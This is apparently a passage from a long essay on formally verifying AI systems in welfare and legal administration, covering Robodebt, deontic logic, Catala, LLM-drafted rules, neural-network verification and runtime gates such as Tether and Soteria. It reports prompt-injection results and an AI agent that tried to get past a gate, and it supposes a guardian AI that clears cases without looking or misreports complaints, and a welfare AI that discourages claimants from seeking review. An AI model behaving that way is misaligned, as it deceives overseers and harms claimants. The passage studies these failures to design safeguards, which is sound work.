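None of these checks compares the rules with the law, so unlawful rules can still be free of conflicts and be followed perfectly by the software.

This happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which billed people for welfare money they had supposedly received in error. The scheme raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for a public inquiry. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019 (The New Daily, 2023).

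The error was in how the scheme worked out people's income. Entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's data showed income over longer periods. The scheme spread this income evenly over the fortnights. With e(x) for the benefit due in a fortnight with income x, and sums over the fortnights in which the person claimed, the two calculations are:

lawful debt = Σ (paid − e(actual income that fortnight))

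Robodebt = Σ (paid − e(annual income ÷ 26))

Suppose a woman has no income for 13 fortnights and claims a benefit of $600 a fortnight. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. Her income for the year is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $150, the averaged income would entitle her to only $175 a fortnight. The software would bill her for 13 × $425, or $5,525, although she owes nothing.

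A theorem prover could have confirmed that the software did this calculation correctly for everyone. But the preface to the inquiry's report, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), calls income averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" for determining entitlement.

Verification could have exposed the problem if someone had written φ from the statute, using fortnightly income. A model checker would then have returned a case like the woman's as a counterexample. But if the team that designed the averaging had also written φ, the software would have passed verification.

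The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made several recommendations that would help to get φ right. It said that new policy proposals should state whether they need a change in the law, and that agencies automating decisions should make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also said that staff should not pursue a debt that is under review or in dispute unless the law expressly allows it. This rule translates almost directly into the open-review formula, with "recover" in place of "suspend".

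### What is owed after a breach

Robodebt was already under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report on the scheme. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging. It owed people these remedies only because it had broken an earlier duty. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, and simple logics handle it badly.

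The philosopher Roderick Chisholm described the problem in 1963. Here is a version for the welfare office, with O for "it ought to be that":

1. O(notice): the office ought to send notice.
2. O(notice → ¬compensate): it ought to be that if the office sends notice, it pays no compensation.
3. ¬notice → O(compensate): if it does not send notice, it ought to pay compensation.
4. ¬notice: it did not send notice.

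These statements are consistent in ordinary language, but in standard deontic logic, lines 1 and 2 imply O(¬compensate), and lines 3 and 4 imply O(compensate). The logic does not allow contradictory obligations, so the four lines are inconsistent, and a solver can derive any statement from them.

Moving the O in line 3 to the front to avoid this gives O(¬notice → compensate), which adds nothing because it already follows from line 1. So does O(¬notice → ¬compensate). The new formula also no longer implies that an office that failed to send notice should pay.

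Temporal logic has a different problem, because nothing that happens later can repair a trace that violates □(suspend → ONCE notice). An office that repays the money the next day therefore fails in the same way as one that never repays it. Similarly, the care robot breaks its rule whether it calls in the fifth minute or never.

One solution is a conditional obligation, written O(compensate | ¬notice). It holds if the office pays compensation in the best of the situations in which it has sent no notice. For a system with a clock, it is often enough to add a second formula with its own deadline, in days:

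□((suspend(c) ∧ ¬ONCE notice(c)) → ◇[0,7] repaid(c))

The verifier should report the two formulas separately. If the designer merged them into "send notice or repay", the office could satisfy the rule by never sending notices and repaying instead. The repayment formula is useful even if a proof shows that the office always sends notice. The formula is then vacuously true inside the model, but it matters if the model is wrong, for instance because the post office loses a batch of letters that the software recorded as sent.

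### Catala

Programmers have been encoding legislation for about forty years, and governments in New Zealand, France and Germany have backed recent efforts, according to *Confidently Wrong* (2026). Statutes usually state a general rule and list the exceptions elsewhere, sometimes many articles later. An ordinary program has to combine the rule and its exceptions into one long condition, which is hard for a lawyer to compare with the statute.

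Catala is a programming language designed to avoid this. *Closing the Loop* (2026) credits it to Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko. The programmer copies each article of the statute into the file and writes the code for it directly underneath, so that a lawyer can check one article at a time. The language uses what *OpenExempt* (2026) calls prioritized default logic, in which a general rule holds unless an exception with higher priority applies. Its basic expression can be written like this:

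⟨e₁, …, eₙ | c :- v⟩

If none of the exceptions e₁ to eₙ applies and the condition c is true, the result is v. If exactly one exception applies, its result replaces v. If two apply, the program stops with an error, and a person has to determine which one takes precedence under the law.

In New Zealand's case, c would be "the form is overdue" and v would be "stop the payment". Once the legislature had exempted the heating supplement, a programmer could add this as another exception under the new article without changing the rest of the code.

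*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) reviews what such work has found. A Catala version of France's family benefits matched the official simulator and exposed a rule that OpenFisca, another system for coding benefits and taxes, had left out. In coding the housing benefits, researchers found many small choices of interpretation through legal analysis and interviews, not by comparing outputs. In an experiment with Australia's Copyright Act, even legally trained coders produced different programs unless they had first agreed on the key terms.

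### Letting an AI write the rules

Coding a statute by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly have language models write the first draft. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) did this for company policies, which are simpler than statutes. A model read the policies of a simulated airline and online shop and proposed rules for a runtime gate. The model could only combine ready-made conditions, such as "the ticket is basic economy", with the names of the tools the gate should block.

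Many of the proposed rules could not work. For example, the shop's policy required the agent to authenticate the customer first. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools used for authentication. Other rules required the customer's approval before the agent could look up a flight, or depended on information that the blocked tool does not receive.

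A simple program that uses no solver or AI found these defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools. It repaired or rejected 37% of the 79 candidate rules for the airline and 13% of the 53 for the shop. The system then merged duplicates and dropped rules that the model proposed only occasionally, leaving 10 rules for the airline and 5 for the shop. In a separate experiment without these checks, 8 of the airline's 14 rules and 3 of the shop's 5 could not function. A larger commercial model made some of the same kinds of error, and its finished rules did not perform significantly better.

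The finished gate cut the share of actions that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline agent and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop agent, counting only actions that changed something, such as a booking or an order. With a different model as the airline agent, the same rules cut that share from 86.9% to 7.1%. The airline agent took only a third as many such actions with the gate, but it completed slightly more of its tasks (47.6%, up from 39.2%). The shop agent completed about as many tasks as before.

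Both policies require the customer to confirm changes, but it is unclear whether one "yes" can cover several changes announced together. The percentages above assume that it cannot. If it can, the rates without the gate were only 36.8% and 13.6%, and the gate cut them to 2.6% and 5.3%.

Rules that pass the structural checks can still have the wrong meaning. Yu and colleagues found several kinds of error:

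- **Reversed.** A phone company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model's rule blocked payment requests when a bill *was* overdue. Replaying old conversations exposed this, because the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 requests in successful ones.
- **Too broad.** "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became a rule that also blocked cabin upgrades, which the policy allows. The hand-written rules used for scoring contained the same mistake, so the comparison with them could not reveal it.
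- **Too weak.** The policy for a travel assistant required the user to have asked for the specific calendar event. The rule only checked that the user had asked for some change, and it let an attacker's event through.
- **Missing.** Of the 40 violations that remained in the shop, 21 broke two clauses for which the model had produced no rule, including one about where refunds may go.

Missing rules may be the most worrying for rights, because the gate cannot detect violations of a clause it does not contain. If the right to an interpreter were left out, the system could deny a claimant an interpreter without violating any of its rules.

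Yu and colleagues also tested the gate against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. They wrote the policies for these tests themselves. In banking tasks, the attackers' success rate fell from 46.5% to zero, although in 8 of 288 trials the agent still sent an injected payment to somebody the user had paid before, which the policy permits. In the three other settings, at most 3.6% of attacks succeeded. But in a workplace chat system, the gate was so restrictive that most organizations would switch it off. The agent's success on ordinary tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%, because the rules allowed it to contact only people and open only links that the user had named, and many ordinary tasks involve names and links that the agent finds in messages.

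### How faithfully models formalize law

Early results on translating statutes into code looked encouraging. In *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025), GPT-4o turned 13 American state laws on data breaches into Python code that almost always ran and captured most of the details well. *Closing the Loop* mentions an experiment in which 88.8% of the Catala code that GPT-4.1 wrote for French tax law was syntactically valid. However, syntactically valid code can still get the law wrong, for example by using the wrong income limit.

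*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tests more directly whether translation preserves a rule's meaning. A model translates a rule into logic, translates the logic back into English, and then translates that English into logic again. A solver checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. The test used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. The two versions were equivalent for 44.7% to 67.1% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. After up to three rounds of repair, the best method for each combination of model and area of law reached about 85% to 95%.

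Exceptions were one persistent problem. The English version sometimes restated an exception as a positive rule, which gave the second logical version the opposite meaning. For example, an exception that frees claimants from a deadline could become a deadline for them. Agreement between the two logical versions also does not prove that the translation is faithful. If the model drops a condition in the first step, the English version and the second logical version will lack it too. Amrollahi and colleagues also translated each rule separately, although statutes often define a term in one section and use it in another.

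Legal text sometimes leaves out assumptions that a strict logical proof needs. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) studied confidentiality agreements. One clause allows the recipient to use information only "for the purpose for which it was disclosed". Legal readers would conclude that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, but a solver cannot derive this without the extra assumption that the agreement states the purpose. When Wang and colleagues relabelled a set of such examples by strict logic, they moved 71 from "follows" to "undecided".

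Language models tend to supply such assumptions without mentioning them. When asked to run formulas through a solver, the models sometimes reported an answer that the solver would not have given. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 83.0% of the time when it judged the formulas itself and 74.5% when a real solver judged them, so anyone choosing by accuracy alone would pick the less faithful method. Both methods are risky when someone's rights are at stake, because a solver may miss a protection that any lawyer would infer, and a model may assume something that harms the claimant. It is safer to have the model write each assumption as a separate line, which a lawyer can accept or reject.

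Disagreement between models can also be useful. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compares nine formalizations of each of ten EU provisions, all written by language models. A solver finds cases where two formalizations disagree, and a model describes some of them as concrete situations. Some of these situations matched controversies among legal scholars.

### Testing the rules against real decisions

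Developers often test code that encodes a law against answers written by someone who has read the same law, sometimes the person who wrote the code. *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026) describes a system for financial law that goes further by changing the encoded rules when the solver fails to find an expected violation, until the solver finds it. This makes the rules agree with the expected answer, so the result is correct only if that answer was correct.

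Bae instead compared code with records that other people had produced. Korean companies state each year whether they legally count as small or medium-sized, which gave Bae 10,901 records. A program based on the main rules matched 83% to 86% of them. Adding one transitional provision, which let some companies keep their old status until March 2018, raised this to 89% to 90%. The provision is not in the main text of the statute, so a coder who read only that text would have missed it.

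The meaning of the transitional provision was disputed. Where Bae's reading and the rival one gave different answers, the records matched Bae's in 130 of 189 cases. When language models wrote the rules, giving them the right provisions seemed to help more if Bae scored the results against Bae's own program than against the records. Part of this difference was built into the comparison, but it suggests that testing against the coder's own reading can make results look too good.

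However, records show what people did, and that can be unlawful. Software that copied Robodebt's averaging would have agreed almost perfectly with the debt notices the government sent. A better test would compare welfare software's results with the decisions of tribunals that hear claimants' appeals, because tribunals apply the law independently of the agency. In Australia, the Royal Commission recommended publishing the tribunal's first-instance social security decisions when they involve significant conclusions of law. Each published decision could become a test case, with the facts as input and the tribunal's ruling as the expected answer.

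## Which part of the AI system the proof covers

A faithful formula settles only φ in the claim C ∥ W ⊨ φ, and someone must still choose C, the part of the AI system that the proof covers. If the welfare office's AI runs on a large language model, C could be the model's neural network, a program that checks evidence for each answer, or a runtime gate between the model and the payment system. The choice determines which rules anyone can prove and how much of the AI's behaviour the proof leaves out.

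### Bounding what a neural network can do

A neural network is a function f that turns one list of numbers into another. A verifier takes a region X of possible inputs and a property ψ of the outputs, and tries to prove:

∀x ∈ X: ψ(f(x))

Even a small region contains far too many inputs to try one by one, so the verifier computes limits on the outputs instead. The simplest method is interval bound propagation, as in the fairness certificates, but its ranges often come out too wide. An example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, slightly extended, shows the alternatives. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, lie between −1 and 1. One neuron computes x₁ + x₂ and another computes x₁ − x₂. Each replaces a negative result with 0, and the network adds the two results. The true maximum is 2, but the methods give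 different limits:

- Ranges: each neuron's result is at most 2, so the output is at most 4.
- Linear bounds: if a neuron's value y lies between −2 and 2, its result never exceeds (y + 2)/2. Adding these bounds for the two neurons gives x₁ + 2, because x₂ cancels out. The output is therefore at most 3.
- Branching: the verifier treats positive and negative values of each neuron as separate cases. In each of the four cases the output is a simple sum that never exceeds 2.

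If the property is that the output stays below 2.5, the first two methods return "unknown" and only branching proves it. But every additional neuron can double the number of cases.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a verifier that splits cases only when it has to. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. ACAS Xu uses 45 neural networks, each of which takes five numbers (the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five pieces of advice. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, which can each be active or inactive, so checking every combination could mean 2^300 cases, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Among other properties, Katz and colleagues proved for most of the networks that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network never advises "clear of conflict". They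 also showed that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that every known method can take exponential time in the worst case.

ACAS Xu is still among the problems in the field's annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list it alongside much larger networks:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Typical property |
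|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The advice is right for given ranges of distance, angle and speed |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Tiny changes to an image do not change its label |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Tiny changes to an image do not change its label |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to one pixel, several or all of them do not change the label |

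The table lists problems that researchers proposed for the competition, and a verifier may run out of time on any of them. *Veriphi* (2026) reports results for a network with 105.8 million parameters, similar in size to VGG-16, that plans cargo for Airbus's Beluga transport aircraft. For 4 of 10 sampled planning problems, the verifier proved that the network's answer was robust to changes of up to 5% in the problem's data. It took 2.6 seconds per problem on average. These proofs do not show that the answers are good.

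Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are much harder to verify. The designers of the competition's vision transformers gave them few layers to make verification feasible. Qwen3-32B, one of the smaller models in the tests of Agent-C, has more than 400,000 times as many parameters as they do. Memory also limits verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the work between two graphics processors, which halved the peak memory for each but made the bounds far too loose for deeper networks. A second way of splitting the work left the bounds unchanged and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39%.

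Better verifiers may well raise these limits. In two months, a team at Stony Brook University used Claude Code to program the tool that came second in the 2026 competition. But a faster verifier would not help with a property like "never violates due process", because nobody can specify which inputs the property covers. For ACAS Xu, five ranges of numbers describe every situation in which another aircraft approaches head-on, but no such ranges describe every case in which a suspension would be unlawful. A language model's input is text, and whether a claimant's letter counts as a reply, a complaint or a request for review depends on its meaning. Specifying exactly the right set of letters would require answering the legal question first. Lawfulness also depends on events outside the network, such as whether the office posted a notice 14 days earlier.

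Some narrower properties have a suitable region. If a small network scores claimants' eligibility from numbers in their files, a verifier could try to prove that a lower income never makes a suspension more likely. The proof would have to compare two runs of the same network, which the competition's specification language has allowed since 2026.

### The argument from undecidability

Some researchers think that proofs about very capable AI systems are impossible in principle. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that no procedure can ensure that a superintelligent system never does harm. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge replied with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which traces the core of the argument to Rice's theorem of 1953. The theorem implies that no program can decide, for every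 possible program, whether that program will ever do some particular thing.

The proof is short. Take any program P that does not itself touch payments, and build a new program from it:

run P, then suspend a payment without notice

The new program breaks the notice rule if and only if P finishes. A checker that could always tell whether a program breaks the rule could therefore always tell whether P finishes, and Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this for every P. Alfonseca and colleagues add that a superintelligence might run any program, so guaranteeing its safety would require a checker that cannot exist.

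CSER replies that engineers need to verify only the program they are building and can design it to make a proof possible. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. CSER also suggests building AI systems that do not run arbitrary programs. This suggestion is less practical now that many AI agents write and run their own programs as part of ordinary work.

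Two other methods get around the theorem. A checker can return "unknown", and a gate can block whatever the checker cannot prove safe. A gate can also run a program in isolation and check its effects before they reach the outside world, which avoids having to predict what the program will do. Both methods will block some harmless programs.

In a newer result of this kind, *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence at once. In the paper, a system is safe if it never makes a false claim, although it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume that it is safe, and it is an artificial general intelligence if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. The simplest form of the proof uses a program that asks the system whether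 the program itself will finish, then runs forever if the answer is yes and stops otherwise. A safe system cannot answer yes, because the answer would be false, so the program finishes. Anyone who trusts the system can work out that the program finishes, but the system can never give that answer.

Panigrahy and Sharan note that looser definitions avoid the conflict. The result would matter little to a welfare office, because a system's inability to answer a question built to contradict it does not prevent a proof that a gate enforces the notice rule.

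### Answers that come with a proof

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Noga Amit and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking each answer instead of the model. The model has to prove to a separate checking program that its answer is right. The test case was finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and the model can support it with the equation 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the left-hand side, and therefore 6. Since 6 itself divides both numbers, it is the greatest common divisor.

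The guarantee is that, whatever the model does, it has at most a small chance of getting the checker to accept a wrong answer. The guarantee does not cover how often the model finds a right answer and a valid proof, which depends on the model's training and on the questions people ask.

A welfare AI could similarly support each proposed suspension by naming the rule, the date of the notice and the income record that triggered the decision. The checker could confirm that the dates and figures satisfy the rule, but not that the income record is accurate. Many legal questions, such as whether a search of a family's medical records was proportionate, cannot be settled by a short calculation like the equation for 84 and 30.

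### How a runtime gate works

A gate doesn't require the model to prove anything. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, built one for AI agents that work by typing commands into a computer. It handles each command in four steps:

1. Proposed action: the agent proposes a command, which may start a program that the agent has just written.
2. Abstraction: Tether runs the command on a disposable copy of the file system, holds back its network traffic and records what it asks the operating system to do. It then translates this record into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as "read", "copy" and "upload".
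3. Rule check: a policy written in the proof language Lean compares each abstract action with the current state, which includes a sensitivity label for every file.
4. Allow or block: if the policy allows every action, the changes take effect and the traffic goes out. Otherwise Tether discards them.

Suppose the welfare agent uploads a file of weekly statistics to a contractor. Tether allows this because the file is labelled "public". If the agent later copies claimants' diagnoses into the file, the file's label changes to "sensitive", and Tether blocks the same upload command. The gate used on company policies in NOMOS, by contrast, had to recognise a violation from the tool call and the information available with it.

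The proof concerns the third step. Let S be the state, a an abstract action, and δ(S, a) the state after the action. Under a policy Π, the next state is:

- δ(S, a), if Π(S, a) = allow
- S, if Π(S, a) = deny

Sistla and colleagues proved seven invariants for a policy with 24 rules. One is that data labeled "secret" never enters the agent's working memory if the memory contains none at the start. Another is that sensitive data reaches only local or approved services. The proofs hold for action sequences of any length and assume nothing about the agent's intentions or abilities. A language model searched for the proofs, and Lean checked them.

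In the tests, Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs within its scope and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless ones (4.7%). Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command, caught 91.6% of the harmful runs and stopped 9.7% of the harmless ones. When given Tether's policy as text, it caught 89.2% and stopped 3.5%. Sistla and colleagues had refined Tether's policy by trying it on benchmark runs, so Tether might do somewhat worse on new tasks.

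Much falls outside Tether's scope. The 344 runs contain only actions that Tether can record and model. It does not model background processes or database queries, although it can block them. A welfare AI would do most of its work in a database, so Tether in its current form would either stop that work or fail to check it. In some other runs, the harm lay only in the content, such as malicious code that the agent put in a file it was allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues conclude that no formal monitor can catch such cases. Tether also cannot guarantee equal treatment or non-interference, because it checks one run at a time.

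The proof does not cover the abstraction step. If Tether missed a way of copying a file, the label would not follow the data, and the invariants would hold only in the model. Sistla and colleagues tested this step with randomly generated workflows and with an AI agent that tried to get past the gate. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as they repaired the gaps. These results are good evidence that the step works, but testing could have missed other gaps.

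A gate also depends on what the office records. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) presents five general rules of the form "no risky action without prior approval" and checks them against recorded runs of AI agents. On one benchmark, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of ordinary runs. The records contained no approvals, so each rule in effect flagged every action of the risky type. In the banking tasks, where ordinary work involves moving money, they flagged 79.2% of ordinary runs.

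A verified monitor doesn't solve this problem. On another benchmark, a monitor with a formally verified core flagged the same 347 of 483 attacks as an unverified one. If the welfare office wants a gate that allows searches only after an official's approval, it first needs a reliable record of approvals that the AI cannot write to.

### Checking a whole plan in advance

A gate that checks one action at a time may detect a problem too late. For example, an agent may close a claimant's old case before the gate detects that it lacks permission to open the new one. Some systems therefore have the agent write a complete plan, which the system verifies before the agent acts.

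*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) does this with Dafny, an automatic program verifier. The plan is a kind of flowchart in which each step calls a tool and each branch has a condition. Dafny tries to prove that every call meets the tool's stated requirements, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the policy. In one example, an airline's policy requires the agent to check, before cancelling a booking, that the customer has not already flown. Dafny rejected a plan that looked up the booking, confirmed that it was less than 24 hours old and cancelled it, because a path led to the cancellation without the required check.

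If the model cannot produce a fully verified plan after several attempts, Soteria continues with the best partly verified one. A gate then checks every call, since the agent may depart from its plan.

Across 207 tasks and four models, Soteria's agents broke none of the encoded rules. As with Agent-C, this follows from the design, so the completion rates are more informative. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88.0% of the airline tasks and 90.4% of the online shop tasks without a violation, compared with 56.0% and 46.5% for the best alternative. On a third benchmark, with long tasks involving files and documents, Soteria completed only 9.3% to 18.6%, depending on the model. Opus without a guardrail completed 30.2% of those tasks, but only 11.6% without breaking a rule.

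The proofs assume that each tool does what its contract states. If a tool called "send notice" reports success but the letter is never sent, the plan still counts as correct in Dafny. Soteria checks tool results against the contracts while the agent works, but it can check only what the tools report. People also have to review the rules, and each benchmark needed between 24 and 41 of them. He and colleagues corrected some rules and added others while auditing their results, so the first versions contained mistakes that the proofs had not revealed.

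Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, use a model checker instead. They translate the agent's plan, a short program, into a finite-state model and check it against temporal formulas. One of their rules for an agent that handles computer security incidents is:

∀□(open_ticket → ∀◇(resolve ∨ escalate))

On every path through the plan, each ticket the agent opens must eventually be resolved or reach the response team. The corresponding rule for a welfare office would be that every complaint the AI registers eventually leads to a decision or a referral. If a plan fails the check, the model checker returns the offending path, which the agent can use to repair the plan.

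CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans in a test, including one that opened a ticket and never resolved it. A simplified version of CaMeL, the gate that CaMeLoT extends, caught only one. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote the seven plans by hand, one for each rule, so the test shows which kinds of rule the method can express but not how often it would catch mistakes in practice. They could fully reproduce only 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies, because the others depend partly or wholly on facts unknown until the plan runs, such as who can currently read a shared file. The model treats tools as black boxes, so it counts a call to "resolve" as a resolution even if the problem remains.

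### Blocking harm is easier than providing protection

A gate can block actions an AI proposes, but it cannot add any. Sistla and colleagues state this limit for Tether, which can enforce safety properties but not liveness properties. Tether therefore cannot make an AI act. Inaction may be acceptable for an AI that suspends payments, but a guardian AI that does nothing leaves people without protection.

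In New Zealand, a guardian would have had to notice that pensioners were missing their heating supplement, find out why, and keep raising the matter with a ministry that believed it was following the law. A gate could not have made the guardian do any of this. There is also no good formula for "investigate". A rule could require the guardian to open a file and write a report, but a careless guardian could do both within seconds, like the official who approves every suspension. Poor effort is also hard to detect, because a report of no problems looks the same whether the guardian searched thoroughly or barely looked.

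Blocking unsafe actions does not ensure that an agent completes its tasks safely and correctly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that this finding rests on a single study. Soteria's results with Opus suggest that a verified plan can help, at least on tasks with clear procedures.

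Plan checking is a partial remedy, because Soteria and CaMeLoT can both reject a plan that leaves out a required later step. But a plan exists only once somebody has given the AI a task, and nobody gave the ministry's staff the task of looking for missing heating payments.

A timer can cover cases that the AI neglects. With time counted in days, and with referred(c) meaning that the office's software has sent case c to a human body such as an ombudsman, the rule could be:

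□(complaint(c) → ◇[0,7] (decision(c) ∨ referred(c)))

If no official has decided the case by day 7, a small program refers it. Because software can make the referral, the rule is enforceable, and proving it requires no assumptions about the AI. The AI must not be able to record a decision itself, or it could stop the timer without doing the work. The group of people who handle referrals also needs enough staff. If 1% of New Zealand's 330,000 annual checks led to a referral, the group would receive 3,300 cases a year, or about 13 per working day.

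The timer starts only when a complaint enters the record, so it does not help people who do not know that they have lost something. To find them, the program would have to check the list of people instead of the list of complaints. It could compare each winter's heating payments with the previous winter's and refer everyone whose payment had disappeared, whatever reason was on file. This would probably have found many of the 16,270 missing supplements at the start of the season. But somebody would have had to include the supplement in the comparison, and it would have missed people who had just become eligible.

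Another remedy is to make the office wait for the guardian:

□(suspend(c) → ONCE cleared(c))

Here cleared(c) means that the guardian has examined the case and found no violation. If the guardian does nothing, the office cannot suspend anyone, so the guardian's neglect delays the office and does not hurt the claimant. The rule still allows a guardian to clear every case without looking. It also cannot help when the harm is a payment that never starts, because the office then has no action to hold back.

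An auditor can test whether a guardian really examines cases by planting some with known violations. If the guardian finds all of 100 planted violations, the auditor can be 95% confident that it finds at least 97% of violations like them. Like other testing, this gives statistical evidence rather than a proof, and the evidence is weak if the guardian can tell planted cases from real ones.

### What gates miss in speech

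Gates are least useful when an AI affects people through what it tells them. A gate treats a letter as a "send" action with a recipient and perhaps some labels. Kekatos and colleagues explicitly exclude judgments about the meaning of free text from the scope of their method.

Suppose a claimant asks the welfare AI whether to request a review, and the AI replies that reviews take months and rarely succeed. The claimant gives up, so no request enters the record, and the open-review formula and the 30-day deadline both hold. The AI has kept the claimant from using the right to a review without taking any forbidden action, and everything it wrote may be true.

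A designer can control some of the wording. A gate could require every decision letter to include, word for word, an approved paragraph about reviews, but it could not detect whether the next paragraph discourages the claimant from requesting a review. A stricter gate would let the AI send only approved templates. Lawyers could then read every sentence in advance, but the AI could no longer answer questions about an individual case. That would be a loss for claimants, since the Court in *Goldberg* saw value in personal conversation as well as letters.

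A second language model could judge the free text. Sistla and colleagues suggest combining their gate with trusted classifiers for harm that depends on content. The guarantee then holds only when the classifier is right, as with the risk threshold for predicted court decisions.

This problem is worse for a guardian AI because much of its work is reporting its findings to officials, courts and the public. It could describe a serious complaint as a minor delay, and officials who read only its summary would have no reason to doubt it. A gate can require the guardian to attach the claimant's original letter to every summary, so officials can at least compare the two.

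## The model of the world on which the proof depends

A gate can make a guardian AI attach a claimant's original letter to its summary, but only if the letter has reached the office. Most of the facts that rights depend on are, like this one, about the world outside the computer. Software can detect a tick in a consent box or a locked door, but it cannot tell whether the person understood the form or whether somebody behind the door wants to leave.

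Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish properties that relate a system's inputs to its outputs from those that relate its inputs to outcomes in the world. A verifier can prove "the software issues no suspension without a notice on file" from the program alone, because the property is about outputs. Proving "nobody loses money without having been told" requires a world model, the W in C ∥ W ⊨ φ, because losing money is an outcome. Properties about harm can be harder still to prove, since whether a suspension harmed somebody may depend on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe.

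### A letter that never arrives

Suppose the software records notice(c) when the postal carrier marks the letter as delivered, and a verifier has proved the notice formula. The carrier then leaves one letter at the wrong building:

letter posted → carrier marks it as delivered → 14 days pass → payment suspended

The trace satisfies the formula and the proof contains no error, but the claimant has lost the payment without warning. The right concerns the letter's arrival:

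□(suspend(c) → ONCE[14,∞) received(c))

To prove this version, the verifier needs an assumption in W that connects the record to the world:

□(notice(c) → received(c))

The proof takes one step with the assumption, but without it the verifier returns the trace above as a counterexample. Nothing in the software shows whether the assumption is true. If 1 in 1,000 letters marked as delivered is lost, about 330 of New Zealand's 330,000 annual checks would begin with a letter that never arrived.

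Sending a text message as well should help. Dalrymple and colleagues note that when two safeguards fail independently, one can multiply their failure rates. If 1 in 100 texts fails, both notices would fail for 1 person in 100,000, or about 3 people a year. But someone who has just lost their home may also have lost their phone, so the true number could be anywhere up to 330. A verifier that assumes independence will still certify the figure of 3 a year.

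### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would give if it worked. The last column applies their scale to the notice rule.

| Level | Kind of world model | For the notice rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | An AI trained on past cases, in which most letters arrived |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts whether a letter will reach the claimant |
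| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, which people test against models of their own | A system that proposes explanations for missing replies, tested on whether it takes lost mail seriously |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts fully audit | "Claimant moves, letter goes to the old address, no reply", with probabilities that caseworkers and postal staff have checked |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of physical law | The letter's journey and the claimant's reaction, derived from physics |
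| 5 | None, because the property holds in every possible world | "The software issues no suspension unless its own log contains a notice at least 14 days old" |

The level 5 property does not mention the post, so unexpected events in the post cannot affect it. Nobody could build the level 4 model. For claimants and officials, level 3 is probably the highest achievable. Dalrymple and colleagues accept such limits and allow one system to mix levels, for instance by using rigorous models of its sensors and weaker models of society.

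In controlled settings, such as aircraft control, engineers can write the world model by hand. For systems that deal with human users or a whole economy, Dalrymple and colleagues expect that machine learning will have to produce it. They suggest, among other things, having language models write causal models as readable programs that experts can audit. They warn that many learned models make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations.

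Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) that a highly accurate model can still be unsafe to rely on. If 1 letter in 1,000 fails to arrive, a model that always predicts "arrived" is 99.9% accurate but misses every person the notice rule is meant to protect. They also point out that a system searching for the best plan can favour actions whose results its model predicts too optimistically. An AI looking for the cheapest adequate way to notify people would therefore tend to choose a channel whose reliability its model overestimates.

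### People as the set of things they might do

An accurate model of human behaviour would be about as complex as the AI it was meant to check. Dalrymple and colleagues avoid the need for one by describing each person with a set of possible behaviours. The verifier must then prove the property for every behaviour h in the set H:

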